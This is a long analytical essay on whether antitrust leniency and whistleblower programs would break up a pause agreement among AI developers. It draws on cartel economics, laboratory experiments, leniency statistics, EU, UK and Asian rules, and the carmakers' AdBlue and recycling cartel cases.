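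| Employee | Evidence | Individual leniency | Reward | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chief | The terms and how the companies agreed on them | Valuable, and available unless the Division sees the chief as the sole originator | Possible, subject to the same exclusion | Doubtful, because the chief helped plan the pause |
| Research lead | The calls and the canceled run | Valuable and probably available | Possible | Likely, if it was reasonable to think the pause a crime |
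| Engineer | The canceled run and one message | Of little use, because the risk of prosecution is low | Possible, but the evidence is thin | Likely, on the same condition |

The policy chief could give prosecutors almost the whole case but also faces the greatest risk of prison. Individual leniency removes that risk if the chief reports first, but if the chief's counterpart at the rival does, the chief may have nothing new to offer the Division. The chief would probably lose a career in the industry either way, so fear that the counterpart will report first is likely to matter more than the possible reward.

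The research lead may be a greater danger to the pause. They knew enough while taking part to worry about prosecution, can prove regular contact with a competitor, and did not plan the agreement. None of the exclusions clearly applies. The research lead may also have heard enough on the calls to notice if the rival cheated, and would then have less reason to stay loyal to the pause.

The engineer's evidence would not prove an agreement, but it might start an investigation. Before opening a preliminary inquiry, the Division considers whether there is reason to believe that a violation may have occurred, how much commerce it affected, whether other agencies are already looking into it and whether the case is worth the staff time. Before asking for a grand jury, it also considers whether it would probably prosecute if the evidence confirmed the suspicion. The Division could easily drop an engineer's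 tip about a pause at that point. The tip would still rule out Type A leniency for both companies, perhaps without either knowing why.

The engineer's expected gain depends mostly on the chance of a criminal fine. Suppose the report could lead to a fine of $100 million, so that a reward at the bottom of the range would be $15 million. If the engineer sees a 5 percent chance of the fine and an even chance that the Division would accept the postal connection, the expected reward is $375,000. An engineer with $1 million in unvested shares would then lose money on average by reporting if the chance of forfeiting them was above 37.5 percent. If prosecutors announced that they would treat pauses as crimes, and the chance of a fine rose to 50 percent, the expected reward would be $3.75 million, and the engineer would gain on average even if reporting meant losing all the shares.

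### Whether employees who support a pause would report it

Many employees might refuse to report a pause, whatever the reward. Someone who believes that the pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe has a reason to stay silent that members of a price-fixing cartel lack. Nobody appears to have measured how strong this loyalty would be. Krotoski and Sidhu cite a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY in which more than half of employees doubted that their company would act on reports of misconduct, and nearly half feared retaliation. Those figures help explain why people bypass their employers when they report, but they concern conduct that the employees thought was wrong.

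Loyalty would have to be almost universal to prevent every report. Suppose 100 people at each of the two developers know about the pause, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 18 percent. If half of such reports led to a conviction, the yearly chance of conviction in the earlier two-developer example would rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent. That exceeds the 15 percent threshold at which, counting penalties alone, each company did better by reporting even if it trusted its rival.

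If the employees were ten times less likely to report, the chance of conviction would be only about 11 percent and the companies could stay silent. Loyalty could therefore make a real difference, especially if few people knew the terms. But not everyone who knew would support the pause. Some might have joined to build the most capable models, hold shares that would lose value during a pause, or resent their managers for unrelated reasons.

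Even supporters of the pause might report it if they thought it had become a sham. If the research lead discovered that the rival was secretly training a forbidden model, the pause would no longer provide the safety that justified keeping quiet. The research lead might prefer to warn the rival's safety staff or the press, but the anti-retaliation law protects only reports to the federal government and within the company.

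An employee who supports the pause could also start the process by accident. They might ask the company's lawyers whether the pause is lawful, hoping to make it more legally secure. If neither the lawyers nor the board had known about the private terms, the company would have to report them promptly after that question to qualify for leniency.

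## What the record shows about leniency and cartel survival

Researchers cannot easily test whether leniency breaks up agreements, even for ordinary price cartels, because they can count only the cartels that authorities catch. A successful program could raise that count by getting members to report, or lower it by deterring companies from forming cartels. Economists have either used field data to infer how many cartels stayed hidden, or set up small cartels in a laboratory where they could observe all of them.

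### Estimating the cartels nobody caught

The best-known American study, Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), covers every set of criminal charges the Antitrust Division filed over 20 years, before and after the 1993 revision. Cartel discoveries jumped immediately after the revision and soon fell back to their old level, according to Lapenta's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023), a background paper for the OECD. The jump remained after Miller accounted for the state of the economy, the Division's budget and the size of fines.

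A hypothetical example shows what can be inferred about hidden cartels from such a pattern. Suppose 40 cartels form each year, and each year the authority catches a fifth of the active ones while another fifth fall apart on their own. The number of active cartels settles at 100, and the authority catches 20 a year. If a leniency program then doubles the share caught, the authority catches 40 in the first year and fewer after that, because fewer are left. If companies keep forming 40 cartels a year, the yearly catch settles at about 27. If it falls back to 20, something else must have changed. Companies may now be forming only 30 a year, in which case about 50 cartels are active at any time.

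Miller concluded that the pattern of cartel discoveries in the United States was consistent with both better detection and fewer new cartels. But discoveries can also fall because detection has worsened. If an authority that usually caught 20 of 100 active cartels caught a larger share for a time and then went back to catching a fifth, its catch would return to 20 with 100 cartels still active. Lapenta notes that Miller's method also assumes that the cartels an authority discovers are representative of the ones it misses.

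Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang worked out how a leniency program could weaken detection in this way. The authority's staff have to prosecute the leniency cases, which leaves less time to look for other cartels. Companies whose partners are unlikely to report then have less to fear, and less reason to apply for leniency themselves. According to Lapenta's summary of their results, leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong as before, but can increase it if penalties are low and leniency cases take about as much work as other cases. In the example, an authority that caught only 15 percent of active cartels each year would leave about 114 of them, more than before the program began.

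Brenner (2009), in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, looked for indirect evidence that the program the European Union introduced in 1996 destabilized hidden cartels. If it did, the weakest cartels should collapse first, so those caught soon afterward should have lasted longer on average, and the authority should later find fewer. Brenner did not find these changes. The program did give the authority better information, and it shortened investigation and prosecution by about a year and a half.

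Brenner's study is fairly weak evidence that leniency leaves cartels intact. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) reports that Brenner's sample had 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003, too few to reveal a modest effect. Most of that period also came before the EU made its program more generous in 2002. The changes Brenner looked for would be good evidence of destabilization, but leniency could destabilize some cartels without producing them.

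Researchers can get around this problem by using company accounts, because a cartel raises its members' profit margins whether or not anyone discovers it. In *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (2019), Dong, Massa and Zaldokas used the fact that countries passed leniency laws at different times between 1990 and 2012. They found that the laws reduced the gross margins of affected firms, which is consistent with some cartels breaking up or never forming. An earlier version, *Busted! Now What?* (2014), also found that the laws led to more cartel convictions. This evidence covers far more firms than the 61 European cartels included, but countries that pass leniency laws may also be getting tougher on cartels in other ways, so the laws may not explain all of these effects.

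Dong and colleagues also found that firms responded to leniency laws by merging more often, in ways that hurt the firms they supplied. A merger can replace a cartel because a single company can set its prices without an agreement.

### When members of a cartel report

In the two-developer example, a member leaves the agreement and reports it on the same day, but real companies have often reported much later. Stephan (2009), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*, concluded that the EU's 1996 program largely failed to persuade members of active cartels to report. Most of the rewards went to members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. Most leniency cases followed, or roughly coincided with, an American investigation of the same conduct. In all but one of the cases that only the EU pursued, the cartel had failed before anyone reported it.

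*Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that companies often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. In these cases, leniency let former members seek lower fines but did not cause the collapse.

The European cases are a poor guide to how quickly an American developer would report, because the American duty to report promptly would now make delay risky. But they suggest that many cartels fail because of ordinary cheating or changes in the market, and that a leniency application is weak evidence of what ended the cartel.

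Lawyers who advise companies on leniency also seem to think mistrust matters less than the theory implies. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) summarizes a survey of more than 60 practitioners that the authority published in January 2026. They rated lower fines as the strongest incentive to apply, closely followed by investigations, raids and the perceived risk of detection. They considered mistrust among cartel members only moderately likely to prompt an application.

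The survey suggests that companies usually need some outside pressure before they race each other to apply for leniency. That fits Harrington's model, in which a stronger case against the cartel sets off the race. But the survey does not rule out fear of betrayal as a motive. A company that worries about detection may be worrying partly that another member will report it, and the practitioners could only describe companies that asked for advice.

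### Cartels in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments are better suited to studying trust, because researchers can change the rules for one group and keep everything else the same. Participants act as companies and earn real money, though only small amounts. The researchers can see every cartel, including those the simulated antitrust authority misses.

In *Blowing the Whistle* (2007), Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten put participants into groups of three sellers with identical products. Each group met only once. If all three sellers agreed, they could discuss prices, but each then chose its own price privately, and the seller with the lowest price won all the customers. After seeing the prices, any seller could report the cartel, and the fine was a share of the seller's revenue. Fewer groups formed cartels, and prices were lower, when reporting could reduce the fine than when it could not.

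In this experiment, a seller that kept its promise and was undercut had no revenue, so it could report the cheater without paying anything. The cheater had all the revenue and faced the whole fine. Leniency let the cheater protect itself by reporting too, which made cheating safer.

In *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008), Hinloopen and Soetevent had the same three people play together as sellers for at least 20 rounds. In each round, the authority had a 15 percent chance of discovering a cartel. Under the leniency program, the first seller to report paid no fine and the second paid half. Compared with fines and detection alone, leniency lowered average prices, reduced the number of cartels, and made those that did form less likely to survive.

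*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni et al., 2012) reports an experiment with pairs of sellers. A seller could report the cartel secretly while choosing its price, before its partner knew about any cheating, or openly after seeing its partner's price. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in the ones that formed. When a partner cheated, sellers punished it by reporting the cartel, even though they were fined too.

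Adding leniency reduced the number of cartels further but made the surviving ones more stable. Pairs whose cartel ended in a conviction were less likely to form another and charged lower prices afterward, so a seller that cheated had more to lose. When the experimenters also paid a reward to the seller that reported, participants reported nearly every cartel and prices fell.

Bigoni and colleagues also tried excluding the ringleader from leniency. This did not change how many cartels formed, but it raised prices. The result somewhat supports the idea that a two-member pause would be more stable if only one developer could get leniency.

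The most direct evidence about the fear of betrayal comes from *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*, which Bigoni and colleagues published in 2015. They varied the size of the fine and the chance of detection separately. Without leniency, participants responded mainly to the chance of detection and the expected fine. With leniency for the first seller to report, the size of the fine mattered most. A high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them itself. Participants could then be fined only if a partner reported the cartel, so the researchers concluded that distrust explained most of the deterrence.

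The earlier coordination game, in which each developer chooses between silence and reporting, gives a similar result. When the penalty is 20, the reporting cost is 3, and the authority can never detect the pause by itself, a developer does better by reporting once it thinks its rival is more than about 26 percent likely to report. If the penalty rises to 100, the threshold drops to about 6 percent. A larger fine gives both developers more reason to fear that the other will report, even though the authority still cannot detect the pause by itself.

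Spagnolo, who developed much of the theory about distrust, helped run both of these experiments. The results still count as evidence, but they would be more convincing if teams with no stake in the theory had found the same thing. Findings also conflict on the stability of the cartels that survive. Hinloopen and Soetevent found them less stable under leniency, while Bigoni and colleagues found them more stable. A plausible explanation for the greater stability is that leniency deters pairs with little trust from forming a cartel, so the remaining cartels are between people who trust each other more. The best-supported result is that leniency reduces the number of cartels people form.

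### Leniency applications since 2015

Lapenta counted 58 percent fewer leniency applications in OECD countries in 2021 than in 2015, and 65 percent fewer across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The pandemic cannot explain the whole decline, because average applications had already dropped 42 percent by 2019. If companies race to report, authorities should instead receive a steady flow of applications.

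A later OECD review of the decade covers a somewhat different group of countries and leaves out American applications. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they come from multiplying the yearly changes together.

| Year | Change from previous year | Approximate level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
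| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Applications had made up much of their earlier decline by 2023, when authorities received 383, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). They fell again in 2024. The French authority says the applications it receives have grown by an average of 45 percent a year since 2020. In its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), the European Commission reported receiving "a significant number" but gave no figure.

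The US record matters most for an American pause, but it is harder to follow. In September 2024 a Justice Department official said that leniency applications had risen steadily since the pandemic (Wilts and Vickers, 2024, *Leniency applications steadily increased post-pandemic*). A year later, Wilts and Vasant (2025) wrote in *US DOJ seeks to expand criminal antitrust initiatives* that the Antitrust Division's supply of criminal cases had shrunk over the previous decade. Both could be true if applications recovered from a very low point.

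The number of applications is also a crude measure of whether leniency works. The OECD figures include companies that apply second or third, and a single well-documented application can be more useful than several poor ones. A fall in applications could mean that leniency has deterred companies from forming cartels. Lapenta considers that explanation too optimistic, because studies in Europe and the United States suggest that the share of cartels that escape detection has stayed high for decades.

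### Why companies may have stopped applying

Many lawyers blame civil damages. In the French survey, 93 percent of practitioners said that the risk of damages suits still deterred companies from seeking leniency, even though French law gives the first applicant some protection. Business at OECD, which represents companies, also cites private lawsuits, along with the cost of applying in several countries. Its members would benefit from lower damages, so it has an interest in making this argument.

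Bodnar and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2021 experiment with groups of three sellers. When victims could claim damages, participants applied for leniency less often and their cartels became more stable. Lapenta notes that the fall in applications was large but not statistically significant, so chance could account for it. The experiment covered only suits that follow an authority's decision. Suits that victims bring without such a decision could expose more cartels and give members another reason to seek leniency.

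The timing of the decline fits this explanation less well. Lapenta found that applications fell in most of nine EU countries that had recently made private suits easier, but in some the fall had begun before the change. Competition Policy International (2022) pointed out a similarly steep decline in the United States, where companies have faced treble damages for generations. *Cartels 2025* (Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley, 2025) argues that damages suits had a particular effect in Europe because they were new and companies could not predict the results. That may well be right about Europe, but it cannot explain the American decline, because damages suits were not new there.

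Heavier conditions and costs are another possibility. Bill Baer, a former head of the Antitrust Division, told an OECD meeting in June 2023 that leniency had become more complicated and expensive from the mid to late 2000s, as more countries introduced programs with their own procedures. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable* (2024) records that he also blamed ACPERA, because its cooperation requirement gave plaintiffs leverage and they increasingly declined to settle with leniency applicants.

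The American duty to report promptly cannot have caused most of the decline, because the Division introduced it only in 2022. At the same meeting Manish Kumar, then the Division's deputy head for criminal enforcement, defended the duty and said experience with it had been positive. The later rise in American applications, if it was as steady as the official claimed, also suggests that the duty did not deter many companies from applying.

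Baer also thought that authorities had come to rely too much on leniency and had let their other ways of finding cartels weaken, much as Harrington and Chang feared. The pandemic offers a rough test of whether leniency depends on other enforcement. Raids by competition authorities fell by 64 percent in 2020 and leniency applications fell by 46 percent, and both then recovered. But a raid often prompts the companies involved to apply, which explains some of the link, and the pandemic disrupted businesses in many other ways.

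The European Commission's experience is more persuasive. About half of its current cartel investigations began without a leniency applicant, and it wants to keep that share so that companies expect to be caught. Its head of cartel enforcement, Maria Jaspers, also credits a new online portal and informal advice to lawyers for the recovery in applications. In *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*, Freshfields doubts that these changes alone could have produced the recovery and adds that the threat of damages has not eased significantly. If so, companies most likely came back because they had a greater fear of detection.

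Recent American enforcement gives mixed evidence about whether that fear is warranted. The Division opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year and filed 24 percent more criminal cases than the year before, according to Sidley's *New US DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026). Courts also imposed over 1,200 percent more days in prison in its cases, though an increase that large means the earlier total was very low. But American cartel fines totaled only $1.6 million in 2025, the lowest in recent memory, according to Mondaq's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*.

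### From price cartels to a pause

Unlike a price cartel, which is secret and profitable, a pause may be public and reduces its members' sales while it lasts. Some of the cartel evidence is therefore much more relevant to a pause than the rest.

Studies of how authorities detect cartels are the least useful for a public pause, though they could matter for a secret pause or for private terms. The laboratory evidence on distrust is more relevant because it concerns what people do when they fear one another.

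In the experiments, reporting a cartel always led to a fine, but prosecutors might never bring charges over a pause. In September 2026, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Unless prosecutors announce that they would treat a pause as a crime, the experiments probably overstate how much developers would fear a rival's report.

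Some companies may apply even while the law is unclear. Jonathan Kanter, who chaired the OECD meeting, complained that companies were using leniency applications as insurance policies and often cooperating poorly. The Division was still encouraging early requests for markers in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

Members' concern for safety could work in either direction. Participants in the experiments valued their cartels only for the money, whereas a developer that values the pause itself can tolerate more doubt about its rivals. But participants also paid fines to punish partners who had cheated them, and a developer that believed a rival was endangering the public might be at least as willing to accept a fine to punish it. Its threat to report cheating would then be more believable than the two-developer example suggested.

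The participants also played for small sums, and none of them risked prison. Executives at AI developers face far larger stakes and have dealt with one another for years. Because of that history, they could trust one another either more or much less than strangers in a laboratory do.

A pause also gives its members less reason to stay than a price cartel does. Cartel members profit from staying, but a developer benefits from a safer world whether it stays or leaves. A member might therefore leave the pause for purely commercial reasons and report it only afterward, as many European cartel members did.

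If leniency did prevent a pause, the merger evidence suggests that developers might merge instead. Two merged developers could slow down together without an agreement for anyone to report. However, the merger would have to pass antitrust review, and it would not slow the developers outside it.

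## Leniency outside the United States and the car-emissions case

An American developer's interest in leniency depends mostly on whether prosecutors would treat a pause as a crime. That hardly matters in the European Union (EU), where the European Commission enforces competition law through administrative fines and cannot send anyone to prison. Its leniency program cancels or reduces those fines, so a developer could have good reason to report a pause to the Commission even if no American prosecutor would bring charges over it.

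The Commission would also have less to prove. Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. A cap on training runs could limit both. The Commission also doesn't need to show a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, the acting head of the Commission's competition department stressed in March that evidence of concerted practices or an exchange of information is enough. The official was talking about pricing software, but Article 101 covers concerted practices in any industry. In Brussels, several weeks of private contact followed by similar delays might be enough, without the proof of mutual commitment that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* need.

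### Immunity and reductions in the EU

Under the European Commission's 2006 Leniency Notice, a company pays no fine if it is the first to supply enough evidence for the Commission to carry out a targeted inspection, or to prove a cartel it could not already prove. Later applicants can still earn a reduction if their evidence adds significant value. The first of them gets 30 to 50 percent off, the second 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent.

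These discounts reduce how much a company loses by reporting second. In the earlier coordination game, a developer did better by reporting if it thought its rival was more than 11 percent likely to report. If it could still report after its rival and get 45 percent off the penalty, that threshold would rise to 20 percent. Companies therefore have somewhat less reason to rush to report in Europe than in the United States, as long as the second company still has useful evidence to offer.

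The European rules are easier on an applicant than the US rules in two respects. They contain no duty to report promptly, so a developer that had kept a pause for three years could still come forward. They also deny immunity to a company that coerced others, but not to the company that thought of the agreement, so a developer that drafted the pause alone and recruited its rivals could report them all and pay no fine.

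A public pause might fall outside the program, however, because the notice applies to secret cartels. A 2019 EU directive, which governs leniency in the member states, defines a secret cartel as one whose existence is partially or wholly concealed. A pause whose members published every term would not fit that definition, but one with some private terms might. A company outside the program can still ask for a lower fine for cooperating, though the Commission has not promised to grant one.

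Civil damages also differ in the EU, where victims recover only their actual loss. An immunity recipient normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, and pays other victims only if they cannot get full compensation from the other cartel members. In the earlier example of a $100 million overcharge, a successful applicant would normally owe $20 million under either system. Without leniency, it could owe $300 million in the United States and $100 million in Europe. Protection from lawsuits is therefore worth less in Europe, and avoiding the fine is a larger part of the incentive to report. The European limit on damages is also more predictable because it does not depend on the applicant helping the plaintiffs.

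The Commission long depended on such applicants. According to EU auditors cited in Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021), leniency applications led to 23 of the Commission's 25 cartel investigations from 2010 to 2017. One application from those years concerned engineers who had agreed on the size of a tank.

### What the carmakers agreed about emissions cleaning

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires more frequent refills or a bigger tank.

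Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish edition of its official summary of the case, dates the infringement from a meeting on 25 June 2009. There the companies agreed to use small tanks in Europe that held enough AdBlue for 10,000 kilometers. For most carmakers that meant 8 to 10 liters, assuming a car used 0.8 to 1 liter per 1,000 kilometers. The three companies confirmed the aim in 2011 and kept coordinating tank sizes and ranges until October 2014.

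The companies knew that with more AdBlue some models could clean their exhaust better than the law required in some real driving conditions, but they signaled to one another that they would not try to. They also exchanged information about tanks, ranges and expected consumption, so each could be fairly sure that no rival would unexpectedly release a cleaner car.

The carmakers never carried out their agreement on tank sizes. The tanks they built stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company's own account, emphasizes that BMW built tanks well above the agreed dimensions and fitted most vehicles with two.

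This did not protect the companies from liability, because the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object". This category covers agreements so likely to harm competition that the Commission does not have to show any actual effect. The closest American equivalent is the per se rule. Developers who signed a pause and then all ignored it could be liable for the same reason.

### Where lawful cooperation ended

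The Commission said that much of the carmakers' joint work was legal. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", in a press release that EACCNY's *Antitrust* reproduces. The Commission had never treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel, and Volkswagen objected that the Commission was entering new legal territory, according to Attwood's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*.

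Because the case was new, the Commission's competition department told the companies which other parts of their cooperation it saw no reason to pursue. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter dated the same day as the decision, gives the reasons for each. Several of these parts have a plausible counterpart among AI developers, though the comparisons in the last column are inferences.

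| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it separately for its own models | A shared set of tests for dangerous abilities |
| Wrote quality requirements for parts | They were minimum requirements, and each company could demand more | A minimum safety standard before release |
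| Concentrated joint development on one cleaning method | Each company could develop and sell others | Joint research on one way of controlling AI systems |
| Planned a supply network for AdBlue | They shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form | Combined statistics on safety incidents |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation | A joint request for a legal limit on training |

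In the first three rows, each company remained free to do better than the shared arrangement. In the agreement that the Commission punished, the companies told one another that they would not do better. The letter carries less weight than the decision because it gives only the department's views. Developers can still take a fairly usable test from it, which is whether an agreement leaves every company free to exceed the standard it sets.

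### The fines and the order of reporting

The Commission announced the decision on 8 July 2021. All three companies had admitted their part and settled, so each received a 10 percent discount.

| Company | Leniency reduction | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100% | None (about €727 million avoided) |
| Volkswagen group | 45% | €502.4 million |
| BMW | None | €372.8 million |

The Commission started from each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the AdBlue system in the EU and its closest trading partners. It took 16 percent of those sales, multiplied that by the 5.27 years the infringement lasted, and added another 16 percent of the sales as a deterrent. The result is almost exactly one year's sales. The Commission then took off 20 percent because the case was the first of its kind.

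The same formula would produce large fines for a pause. If a developer with €5 billion of relevant yearly sales in Europe paused for one year, its fine would start at 32 percent of those sales, or €1.6 billion. The Commission could choose other percentages or grant another discount for novelty, and it cannot fine a company more than 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. It would also have to decide which sales were relevant, since an unreleased model has none. But even a quarter of the €1.6 billion would be several times the standard American maximum of $100 million.

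Daimler reported the contacts on 9 December 2015, and Volkswagen applied for a reduction in July 2016. The Commission inspected the companies in October 2017. BMW did not get a leniency reduction. If it had come second and earned the 45 percent reduction that Volkswagen received, its fine would have been more than €150 million lower.

The timing fits poorly with the theory that leniency breaks up agreements. The carmakers gave up on a common tank size 14 months before Daimler reported the agreement, so the report cannot have caused the collapse. The risk of detection probably rose in between. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, which drew investigators' attention to diesel exhaust in other countries too. The Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated the cheating. But a company with old meeting notes about exhaust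 cleaning had new reason to worry that investigators would read them, much as Harrington's model would predict.

Daimler may also have been learning from experience, since it was then under investigation for a truck cartel that MAN, a truckmaker in the Volkswagen group, had revealed. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while Daimler got only a reduction, according to the European Commission (2016). No public evidence connects the two cases, but seeing a competitor escape a fine of that size would show a company the advantage of going first.

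Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) pointed out that customers could still sue Daimler for damages despite its immunity. In such suits, the Commission's decision is binding proof that the infringement took place.

### The vehicle-recycling case

Daimler, now called Mercedes-Benz, reported another cartel a few years later and avoided a fine of €35 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*. On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million over this cartel, which concerned the recycling of old cars.

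Inquirer's *EU fines 15 carmakers $495 million over recycling cartel* reports that the companies had agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantle old cars and to reduce consumer pressure for more recycling. To reduce that pressure, they agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material it contained. If buyers could not compare cars on these points, carmakers had little reason to exceed the legal minimum. The Commission reduced Renault's fine because the company had asked to be left out of part of the advertising agreement, according to American Recycler's *EU Commission assesses recycling fines on car manufacturers*.

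The first report came late in this case too. The cartel lasted about 15 years and ended in 2017, but Mercedes-Benz did not apply for leniency until September 2019, and Stellantis, Mitsubishi and Ford applied only after the inspections of March 2022, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*. The agreement had more than a dozen members, any of which could have reported it at any time, yet it survived until well after most of them must have known about leniency. That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a pause to last. But carmakers may simply not have thought of recycling as something a cartel could cover, and that view has been harder to justify since 2021.

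### How close a safety pause comes to these cases

In a pause, as in the emissions case, competitors would meet to discuss technology, not prices, and agree not to do something that each of them could do. They would no longer have to fear that a rival would suddenly offer a better product. Because nobody fixed a price in the emissions case, a developer's lawyers could not dismiss the European risk by saying that a pause involves no price fixing.

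A pause would have almost the opposite purpose, since its members would hold back a product they believed endangered the public, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that protects it. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, makes a similar distinction. According to Clubic, he warned that AI developers could be accused of manipulating quality if they collectively agreed not to deploy safety measures. An agreement to apply the same safety tests and never go beyond them would be very close to what the carmakers did, even if its members presented it as a safety pact.

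Under EU law, Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if the companies prove that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in the market. The consumer-benefit condition may be easier for a pause to meet than it looks. The Commission's current guidelines let companies count benefits to society at large if the affected customers are a substantial part of the group that benefits, and a catastrophe would almost certainly harm subscribers too. Necessity is the difficult condition, because the Commission could ask why each developer needed its rivals' promises to make its own products safe. The companies could reasonably answer that they face a collective action problem, but no court has accepted that argument for AI.

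The emissions case is only a limited guide to the outcome. The Commission found an infringement even though smaller tanks had an environmental benefit, since a lighter car burns less fuel and emits less carbon dioxide. But the companies settled, so no judge heard the argument. The Commission has also dropped a similar case. In 2014 it accused Honeywell and DuPont of limiting both the supply and the development of a new refrigerant for cars. Cleary Gottlieb recounts that the Commission closed the investigation three years later, after reviewing the evidence and after three complainants had withdrawn.

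### Britain's exclusion for published agreements

The United Kingdom can fine companies and imprison individuals. Crimes under the *Enterprise Act 2002* include agreeing with a competitor to limit the supply of a product or service in the country. The restrictions have to be reciprocal, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to CMS Law-Now's *Businessmen acquitted of cartel offence* (2015). An agreement to delay the release of new models to British customers could fit this description. A limit on training in American data centers would fit it less well, though it would delay the same models.

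The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) runs the British leniency program. A company that reports first, before any investigation, avoids a fine if it meets the conditions. The CMA also protects the company's current and former employees and directors from prosecution if they cooperate, and does not ask a court to disqualify directors who cooperate. Disqualification bars a person from running a company for up to 15 years, so it matters even to an executive who does not expect to go to prison. The protection for former staff would help the research director in the earlier example, who had changed employers.

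Under section 188A of the British act, which has no American equivalent, the members of an open pause would not commit the offense if their arrangement provided for its own publication before it took effect. The notice must name the companies and products, and describe the arrangement well enough to show why it might count as a cartel. Ashurst's *The UK criminal cartel offence* explains that the notice must appear in the London, Edinburgh or Belfast Gazette, the official newspapers of record. Publishing the details in an essay on a chief executive's website would not meet this requirement.

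Telling customers directly also works, but only if they get the information before they agree to buy. That is easy with new subscribers but harder with existing ones. Another exclusion covers agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement.

Executives not covered by these exclusions would have another defense. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* protects a person who, before making the agreement, took reasonable steps to have its nature disclosed to lawyers for advice before the companies made it or carried it out. The Act does not require the lawyers to approve the agreement. American law has no such defense, as Glad warned. Executives at large AI developers would almost certainly consult lawyers about a pause, so the threat of a British prison sentence should not frighten many of them into reporting one.

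The exclusions and the defense cover only the individual offense, so the CMA could still fine a developer up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. A Gazette notice would even help the CMA, because it would be a signed description of the agreement, written to show why the agreement might be illegal. Plaintiffs in California could read it too. Publication would therefore remove one reason for an executive to report a pause, but it would give the company's lawyers new reasons to worry. It would also not cover private terms that the notice left out.

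### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan is more lenient toward the second company to apply, which can get up to 60 percent off its fine if it applies before an investigation begins. Forty of those percentage points depend on how much its cooperation helps. In the coordination game, a 60 percent discount would raise the threshold for reporting to about 29 percent.

South Korea normally halves the second applicant's fine, but not if the cartel had only two members. Under the same rule, if two developers paused together, only the first to report would get leniency. If four paused together, the second to report could still have its fine halved.

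China's antimonopoly law expressly prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or new products, so its wording fits a pause more closely than the Sherman Act's does. The Chinese authority has considerable discretion over whether to reduce or cancel the fine of a company that reports an agreement. A Chinese developer would probably care more about whether its government approved of the pause than about reporting before the other participants.

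### Reporting in one place and filing everywhere

Immunity in one jurisdiction gives a company no protection in another, even inside the EU. The freight company DHL applied to the European Commission for immunity over a freight-forwarding cartel and sent a short application to the Italian competition authority. The Italian authority decided that the short application did not cover road freight, and gave first place on that part to Schenker, a competitor that had applied later. DHL argued that its application in Brussels had covered everything. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016) that the two applications were legally independent and that the Italian authority did not have to interpret one in light of the other.

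Since Britain left the EU, a company seeking leniency also has to deal separately with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA announced fines of over £77 million in the recycling case on the same day that the Commission announced its fines, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. Mercedes-Benz had reported to both authorities and paid no fine to either.

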